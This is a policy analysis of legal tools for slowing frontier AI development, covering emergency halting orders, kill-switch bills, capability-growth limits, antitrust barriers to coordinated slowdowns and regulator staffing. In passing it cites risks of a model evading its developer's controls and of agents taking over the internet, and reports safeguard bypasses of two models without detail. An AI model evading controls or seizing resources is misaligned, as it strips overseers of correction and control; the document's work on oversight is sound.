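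- A final order required a written finding. It would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.
- Each order had to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary had to lift it once the developer met them or the risk passed.
- The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

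The two orders together could last 135 days without a renewal. A developer that ignored them throughout would face up to $1.35 billion in penalties for one continuing violation, at $10 million a day, far more than California's $1 million. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the bill's criminal charges for willful violations might deter it more.

The power covered training and internal use, so officials could have used it to interrupt recursive self-improvement at a particular company. It would not have helped an official who thought developers as a group were going too fast, because the finding had to concern one model and an imminent danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July text, objected that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

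A developer also has to be able to carry out the order. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Such an order would work on copies the developer controls, but not on copies other people run from stolen or published weights.

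### SAFE's speed limit and its delay

SAFE would give CAISI a power that no halting order provides. In the passage Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. The inputs presumably include compute, so CAISI could both limit research compute and reserve part of the work for people.

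In the passage, companies specify limits as well as adhere to them. If each company chose its own, the limits would differ, and a cautious developer's rivals might choose lenient ones, though their promises would at least be binding. For a coordinated slowdown, CAISI would do better to set one limit for everyone, or to publish each company's limit so that the others could decide whether it was strict enough.

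SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary would get the emergency halting power almost immediately. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the speed limits would presumably begin in January 2029. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that speed, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest training runs would be about four times as big by the time the limits began.

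CAISI would need some of that time to hire people and write rules that it could enforce. But the delay also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a limit on the rate of growth starts from each company's size on the first day. The law would therefore protect the advantage of whichever company grew most during the 18 months. Congress could remove this incentive by measuring growth from a date before the bill was published. A company that had grown faster than the limit allowed would then have to wait until the limit rose to its level before growing further.

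Congress could also write a temporary rule into the law itself. For instance, a waiting period before internal use of a new model would need far less preparation than a limit on capability growth. It might be a poor rule, but it could start within weeks, and CAISI could replace it later.

### Amodei's principles and Sanders's ban

In November, Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, so that recursive self-improvement never became complete, and control the pace of the frontier as a whole. A law could include either of these last two limits without the other. A company that built a far stronger model by buying many more chips, with people still doing the research, would comply with the limit on self-improvement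 but break a limit on overall pace. A company that automated all of its research might break the self-improvement limit yet stay within the overall pace limit for a while, if the research went badly.

These principles go well beyond the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge in Washington would have made the decision. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would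 have had 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

None of the October draft's reported terms would have limited the pace of development. An industry could keep every model it released below the draft's threshold and still automate its research as fast as it could. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had been making since June. That may explain why a limit on pace was missing, because Amodei dates the change of mind about slowing down to the months after June.

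Senator Sanders's proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal would allow no further progress above some level of capability. A ban helps with an assurance problem because nobody has to measure a growth rate, any large training run is suspicious, and an American company can't profit much from building a model that it may not legally use. But it is hard to decide where to draw the line. A ban on anything stronger than today's best models would leave existing products alone, while a lower line would take away tools that people already depend on. A line based on training compute would also need to fall every year as methods improved.

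In December 2025, Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centers. A moratorium would slow the growth of compute only gradually, since companies could keep using their existing centers and move chips from serving customers to training. They could also build abroad.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A supporter of Sanders's ban could fairly reply that the people selling AI should not decide whether it is safe. But this is an argument for outside control in general, which a strict speed limit would also provide.

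### What existing law allows

The American government has already kept models from the public without a new law. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter in June requiring export licenses for Mythos and Fable, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item, and the department can send one without first writing a general rule. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) shows that six days after the controls took effect, four members of Congress from both parties asked the department to explain its legal authority and its technical evidence.

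Export controls are a poor way to slow research. They cover transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals, so they can quickly make a worldwide release illegal. But they don't generally stop a company's American employees from training a model or using it to build the next one. The restrictions would still hurt AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers.

Presidents have broader emergency powers, but Congress wrote them for other purposes:

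- **The Defense Production Act**, which President Biden used to require reports on training runs, might also serve a president who wanted to assign data centers to other work, leaving less compute for training.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. It fits a foreign government stealing a model much better than an American company training one.
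- **The Communications Act of 1934** lets a president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Whether a data center is such a facility is unclear.

Courts might not accept these uses. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a year-long slowdown under a law about telegraphs would face the same objection. Trump's claim in September to "tremendous" power over AI companies is partly right. The government can stop a release quickly, but a president probably could not use existing law to limit every developer's research for long.

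Emergency powers also give companies little assurance, because a developer can't count on a president to restrict its rivals as well. In August, a letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework that would let companies understand the rules. The July version of FRONTIER would have gone further by making orders issued under it the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected developers from another surprise like the one in June, but it would also have ruled out a tool that had worked quickly.

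Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model. If it finds serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The European Commission could keep a model from European customers, but it could not order a company in California to stop training it. Losing those customers would still reduce what a company gains by racing. Before ordering anything, the Commission can also hold talks with a developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. In principle, several developers could each offer the same commitment to slow down, as a way of reducing systemic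 risk. The drafters probably didn't expect this, and for it to work the Commission would have to accept that going too fast is itself a systemic risk.

### Rules, lawsuits and incumbents

To write a regulation under a new law, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and then issue a final rule. FRONTIER's July version allowed 180 days for three sets of rules, covering companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent evaluators, and the changes to a model or a framework that would trigger new duties. That is very little time, because the office that would write the rules does not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions.

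Someone will sue over the rules once they are issued. American courts now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and they expect Congress to have clearly authorized any agency action of great economic importance. SAFE's explicit power to limit the growth of capabilities would help in such a lawsuit, which is one reason for Congress to act instead of leaving presidents to stretch old laws. Developers might also argue that a limit on training restricts free speech, since some courts have treated computer code as speech.

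A company could challenge the specific limit in court more easily than CAISI's power to set one. CAISI would have to explain why it chose 1.5-fold growth over twofold, and how it knew that the company had exceeded the limit. The company could bring in an expert with a different capability index that showed no breach. Chip-hours are harder to dispute, so a regulator that expected years of litigation might prefer to limit compute, even though capability matters more. A judge could also suspend the rule during the case, which would leave several companies free to race at the same time.

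Critics such as Sacks suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors, and some speed limits would do that. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations, while a smaller rival's uses 10²⁶ and can grow 2.5-fold a year. If each company may increase its own compute only 1.5-fold a year, the leader stays ten times ahead. If everyone faces a fixed ceiling of 10²⁷, the rival catches up in about two and a half years, but the leader can't grow at all. If the shared ceiling starts at 10²⁷ and rises 1.5-fold a year, the leader can keep growing and the rival catches up in about four and a half years.

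The shared rising ceiling looks best of the three if the aim is to slow the most capable models without freezing the market. But it brings more companies to the frontier over time, which makes an agreement harder to keep.

Exemptions for small companies help newcomers but can leave gaps. FRONTIER's July version put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A research company funded by investors, with nothing to sell, could have spent more than $10 billion on AI and still avoided those duties, although it would have been subject to emergency orders.

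Limits can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when they end. If a cap holds the growth of training runs to 1.5-fold a year for three years while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, runs become 3.4 times as large and the chip supply 15.6 times as large. When the cap expires, developers can increase their runs about 4.6-fold at once and apply three years of improvements in methods. The resulting model might be a bigger jump than any that safety researchers had dealt with.

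Lifting the cap gradually would reduce the danger. If the law then let runs grow fourfold a year, they would take a little over three years to catch up with the stock of chips, which would still be growing 2.5-fold a year. Congress could also limit chip purchases from the start, though that would hurt customers who only want to use existing models. Even if the cap ended abruptly, it would not necessarily have been a mistake, because researchers would have had three more years to study models that were dangerous enough to learn from and weak enough to control. But companies would have to believe the cap would last. If they expected Congress to repeal it after the next election, they would stockpile chips in the meantime.

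## Competition law and permission to cooperate

Until Congress limits the pace of AI development, developers that want to slow down together have to agree on a limit themselves, which may be illegal. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a coordinated slowdown is an agreement to compete less at building better models.

### Why a safety motive may be no defense

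Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as unreasonable *per se*, meaning in every case. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made such an agreement, but not that it did any harm, and the companies can't defend it by showing they had a good reason.

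Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by letting them make a product that none could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

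An agreement to improve models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. Developers would argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply, because judges save it for practices they know well and no court has ruled on an AI safety pact. Even if they won that argument, they could still lose under the rule of reason, which weighs effects on competition rather than benefits such as safety.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers from discussing fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society said that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real, because Congress had chosen competition and companies could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition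 itself was harmful. Amodei makes nearly the same argument for coordination when he says that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe.

An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. But the decision left room for professional rules that promote competition. Developers could argue that a shared safety test makes customers more willing to buy AI and so enlarges the market. They would have a harder time making that argument for a rule that everyone must wait six months.

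In 1969, the Justice Department sued the biggest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to conspire to delay the controls. AI developers would be slowing down for a different reason, to make AI safer, but they too would be rivals agreeing not to get ahead of one another in a technology.

### What the legal risk does to the game

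The Sherman Act allows prison sentences of up to ten years, but prosecutors normally seek them for secret cartels, so executives who publicly announce a safety pact probably face little risk of prison. Private lawsuits are the more likely problem. A successful plaintiff receives three times the damage suffered, and a court can make any one member of a conspiracy pay the whole sum.

Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $240 a year, and a jury finds that an agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less for one year. The damages would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion.

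In the two-company game, mutual slowing was worth 4 to each company, and a company needed to be two-thirds sure of its rival before it slowed. If a mutual slowdown carries an expected legal cost of c for each company, slowing is worth (4 − c)p, where p is the probability that the rival slows. Slowing then beats racing only when p is above 2 ÷ (3 − c). If c is 0.5, each company must be 80% sure of the other. If c is 1 or more, slowing never beats racing, even if the rival is certain to slow, because racing while the rival slows is worth at least as much as slowing together. Antitrust law can therefore turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma even if nobody has won a case.

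Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer can lawfully slow down alone, even in the hope that others will follow. But the promise that best solves an assurance problem is a conditional one, in which a developer says it will slow down if its rivals do. If a rival's chief executive replies "I agree", a plaintiff's lawyer will argue that the exchange was an offer and an acceptance, and therefore an agreement under Section 1.

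### Safer and riskier kinds of cooperation

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Nobody gives up any freedom to compete |
| Warning rivals about attacks and security flaws | Low | The information is technical and has little to do with prices or plans |
| Common safety tests and standards | Low to moderate | Courts normally use the rule of reason, but a standard can shut out small rivals |
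| Sharing plans for training runs or launches | High | A company that knows its rivals' plans can relax |
| Agreeing to pause after a bad test result | High | Companies give up the freedom to continue, though only after evidence of danger |
| Agreeing on release dates or a limit on capability growth | Very high | It closely resembles a limit on output |

The forms of cooperation that carry the least legal risk also do the least to slow AI development. They are still worth having, and companies may be avoiding some of them needlessly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said in comments to federal officials that AI collaboration on safety testing and standards is often good for competition.

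Existing statutes cover some of the table's upper rows. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can register a joint research venture with the government. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages. The act might suit a shared safety laboratory, but probably not a promise to do less research. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Congress has struggled to renew it for the long term, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ArcaMax.

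An intermediary such as METR could reduce the risk of sharing plans by telling each developer only whether the other was complying. But the developers would still have an agreement on pace, which is in the bottom row.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

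Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price rose, but these plaintiffs say that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that under this theory subscribers pay partly for a stream of improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. The plaintiffs concede that the products don't yet show the effect, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they plan to release models.

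The complaint's evidence is almost all public. It treats Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. It also cites the July statement and alleges that a working group from the companies had met regularly since that month. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the filing contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

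Amodei's essay said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as a sign of intent. Other executives may conclude that they should avoid publicly asking the government whether a plan is legal, which would be bad for everyone.

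The claim of an agreement looks fairly weak on the public evidence. Musk's reply was three words, and Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so the July statement's appeal to the government is probably lawful. The working group could be more dangerous for the defendants. They have a good defense if its members discussed only tests and security. If the members discussed the timing of training runs, the plaintiffs may have a real case. If the judge lets the lawsuit proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the group's emails.

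Proving harm would be hard as well. METR's October report suggested that Anthropic was speeding up, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the plaintiffs would need to show that both companies would otherwise have moved even faster. An order forbidding the companies to coordinate might matter more than damages, since it could end talks that had barely started.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. They also do not claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

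The case is at an early stage. When Levine updated the account on October 3, all four companies had received the complaint, and their answers were due on October 14 and 15. The court had not approved a class and had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### An exemption from Congress

Only Congress can change what the Sherman Act forbids. On July 23, 2026, Democratic Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Five Republicans and four Democrats co-sponsored the House version, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

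The sponsors were mainly worried about *distillation*, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. They accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. The bill summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes a "targeted affirmative defense" for developers that work together in good faith and only to address a covered AI security risk. Price-fixing and monopolization would remain illegal, as Senator Banks's office (2026) stressed.

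The bill may cover more than distillation. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, reports that it would also let companies agree to delay or limit some AI work if they notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. A court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risks worse. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains an exemption proposed by Representative Bob Latta that also covers rivals that coordinate delays to reduce security risks. In a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the Senate bill, gave "a serious loss of control" as an example of the threats it should help with. If the final law defined covered risks that broadly, it might permit a coordinated slowdown.

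Even with an affirmative defense, subscribers could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they met the conditions. The word "exclusively" would make this harder, because slowing down also saves a developer a great deal of money on computing, and a plaintiff would argue that the savings were part of the purpose.

Congress first considered a major bill on sharing information about cyber threats in 2011 and passed one in 2015. Attaching an antitrust exemption to the annual defense policy bill would be quicker. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in 2026. But when the subscribers sued in September, they noted in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption. If Congress doesn't pass the Schiff-Banks bill before the current session ends in early January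 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. By September the bill had a prominent opponent in Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate.

### Letters and guidelines

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, issues similar advisory opinions. Developers must describe the plan in detail, so they have to agree on most of it before they know whether it is legal.

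These answers often take months (Schnabel and Crane, 2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*). Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which supports the Schiff-Banks bill. The agencies can move faster. In 2020, they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They may be willing to consider an AI plan, since a senior American official has said that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

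General guidelines would help companies that have no finished plan to submit. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors free markets, asked them to include clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies last issued such guidelines in 2000 and were still updating them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidelines could at least confirm that enforcers will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research, as an article in Lawfare proposes.

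Neither a letter nor a guideline binds a court or a private plaintiff. Even if the Justice Department had approved the September plan in advance, the four subscribers could still have sued, although a judge might have given the department's view some weight.

### Talks that the government convenes

At a meeting like the one Speaker Johnson proposed, officials could discourage executives from discussing prices, but their presence would not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their program. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval from officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had not authorized those officials to grant it.

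The Defense Production Act lets a president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies after finding a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general must also find that the government can't reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. Officials then supervise the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement get a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, including suits by private plaintiffs.

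The federal emergency agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate makers of medical supplies, and its agreement took effect in August, about five months after the president declared a national emergency. A president could arguably use it for AI by citing the danger that Amodei described, a swarm of agents taking over the internet. President Trump, who dismissed the warnings in September, seems very unlikely to make that finding. But a later president could use the power without waiting for Congress to pass a new statute.

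### A rule that leaves nothing to agree on

If the government limits the pace of AI development, developers don't need an agreement with each other. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that landlords who all charged the legal maximum rent were obeying the city's rent control and had not conspired. Developers that all obeyed a federal cap on compute would likewise not be conspiring.

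The government would have to choose the limit itself. If a law let developers meet, choose a limit and send it to an official for automatic approval, a court might decide that the limit was really an agreement among the developers. This is another reason for CAISI, rather than the companies, to set the limit if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act.

| Route | What it requires | Likely time | Protection from subscribers' suits |
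|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | An act of Congress | Months if attached to a bill that must pass, otherwise years | Yes, if the companies meet its conditions |
| Business review letter | A detailed plan and the Justice Department's consent | A week to many months | None |
| Guidelines | A decision by the two agencies | More than four months so far | None |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Findings by the president and attorney general | About five months in 2020 | Yes |
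| Binding limit | An act of Congress, usually followed by detailed rules | A year or more | Yes, for obeying it |

A sensible government could use several of these. It could issue a letter within weeks to protect shared tests and evaluators while Congress worked on the limit. The letter would be useful even if Congress never finished, because many measures that raise trust between developers don't involve promises about pace. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

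### Whether the companies should get a waiver

Amodei and Altman disagree less than the lawsuit makes it seem. Amodei asked for a waiver for conversations, and Altman said OpenAI could start work on safety without one. Both can be right about outside evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own. Altman's answer is much less convincing for an agreement between companies to limit the rate of progress. A waiver covering only conversations would not protect such an agreement either, because the companies would still be liable for what they agreed to.

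FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was hostile from the start, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption could then let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson was speaking for himself, but the administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

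Sacks also opposed an exemption. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse, but they still see a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Ferguson's concern is serious even if the companies are sincere. A developer that knows its rivals won't release anything better before June has less reason to cut its prices in March, even when the companies have never discussed prices. An exemption could limit this damage by requiring a government observer at every meeting, banning discussion of prices or customers, letting smaller developers take part, and expiring after a year or two. Companies that want a slowdown for safety should be willing to accept those terms.

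Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted rejected an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several didn't trust Congress to write a good exemption. Another pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and suggested prompt review letters to reassure companies and set limits. At least one expert was open to an exemption, and one preferred that the government regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives wouldn't keep it safe.

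Guidance is probably enough for joint testing and research. It is a poor basis for an agreement on pace, because the tools experts favor would leave developers open to suits like *Buist*, and the 1978 decision leaves them little room to argue safety in court. Direct regulation looks better for such an agreement than guidance or an exemption, because it protects companies that comply and lets someone other than the companies set the pace.

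### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development". That wording describes a coordinated slowdown even more directly than the Sherman Act does. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

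In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million under this ban because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did so even though the companies had not fixed any prices. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

European law provides a defense in the treaty. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that safer models are technical progress and that customers benefit from them. They would have more trouble meeting the last condition, because a coordinated slowdown needs every leading developer to join.

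The Commission can also give companies informal guidance on a new question, as it did for medicine makers during the pandemic. But the Commission may not be very receptive, since its antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. Commitments under the AI Act might avoid the antitrust problem, since each developer would make its own promise to the Commission without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

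## Staff, money and technical facilities

A government that limits the pace of AI development, rather than leaving that to the companies, needs people who can choose the limit, check that developers comply and defend the limit in court. An authority's *regulatory capacity* consists of these people, along with money, access, legal powers and independence. Britain has a well-funded testing institute that cannot block a model. The EU AI Office can block one, but it has only about 40 people working on the safety of the most advanced models. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet it gives its civilian testing center between an eighth and a sixth of what Britain spends on its institute.

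### What the work requires

Reading an incident report and defending a halting order take very different skills, and an agency that is good at one may be very poor at the other.

| Task | Skills | Computing power | Access to models | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | AI engineering, security analysis | Little | Usually none | Low, but with strict rules on trade secrets |
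| Building tests | Machine learning, plus hacking or biology | Moderate | Older or open models will often do | High for weapons-related tests |
| Running tests | Engineering, statistics | A lot | Unreleased models, some with safeguards removed | Same as for building them |
| Inspecting companies | AI research, auditing, interviewing | Little | Internal models, logs and training records | Depends on the company's government work |
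| Deciding | Judgment, with technical advice | None | None | High if the evidence is classified |
| Defending decisions in court | Law, expert testimony | Enough to repeat the test | A saved copy of the model | High if the test is secret |

Testers must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has estimated what CAISI's work would cost. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

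Building tests and standards is the largest item in that estimate, at $24.6 million a year. The institute expects engineers to move to other work after the first wave, because a good test can go many years without a major update. That looks too optimistic for hacking tests. The model OpenAI launched in June failed every run of the UK institute's hardest cyber range, and the one it launched in November completed all 12, so an agency that had reassigned its test builders over the summer would have needed them back by the end of the year.

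Security clearance requirements limit whom governments can recruit. American agencies normally clear only citizens, a top-secret clearance can take most of a year, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Britain is more flexible: according to *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from its AI Security Institute, recruits need a criminal record check and baseline clearance, and the institute may hire people of any nationality, though it strongly prefers candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check.

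In court, an agency would also need a saved copy of the model it tested. Developers update their models often, and a judge would learn little from a test repeated on a newer version.

### How many testers?

Suppose there are six frontier developers, each making four major releases a year, and officials test every release in three risk areas. Suppose also that each test takes 40 person-days and a tester works 220 days a year. All five numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the job.

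The tests take 6 × 4 × 3 × 40 = 2,880 person-days a year, or about 13 full-time testers. Monthly tests of internal models would reveal much more about recursive self-improvement but would take three times as many people. Placing six resident evaluators, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, in each company would add another 36 people.

| Work | Person-days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
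| Testing major releases only | 2,880 | 13 |
| Testing internal models every month instead | 8,640 | 39 |
| Six resident evaluators per company | 7,920 | 36 |
| Monthly tests and resident evaluators together | 16,560 | 75 |

The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Thirteen testers would therefore cost about $4.6 million, and 75 people would cost about $26 million, which is well above CAISI's entire budget. The 75 don't include anyone to read incident reports, build new tests or argue in court. They would also need roughly 8 to 13 managers and administrators, based on the institute's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

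The average workload understates how many testers the agency needs in busy months. One release takes 120 person-days to test, and the federal government gets 30 days of early access, or about 21 working days, so each release would need six people working on it full-time. If three developers launched in the same month, the agency would need 17 testers but would have 13.

The figure of 40 person-days is the least certain, and testing costs rise in proportion to it. If a second team repeated every test, the number of testers would double from 39 to 78. The number of resident evaluators could be too low as well, since regulators had roughly 110 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone in 2012. Having that many at each of six AI developers would take about 660 people.

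### Four agencies compared

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Probably a few dozen | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, about 40 of them on model safety | Secret |
| **Yearly budget** | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £60 million, before new money announced in October | Part of the European Commission's budget | Secret |
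| **Power over developers** | None | None | Can demand documents, restrict or withdraw models, and fine | Decides which models the June order covers |
| **Access to models** | By agreement | By agreement | Compulsory on request since August 2026 | Voluntary |

Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for 2026, out of at least $55 million for its parent agency's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks spending bills. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at eight times, counting only the $10 million from Congress.

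CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), by October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three senior officials from its staff of a few dozen to the White House.

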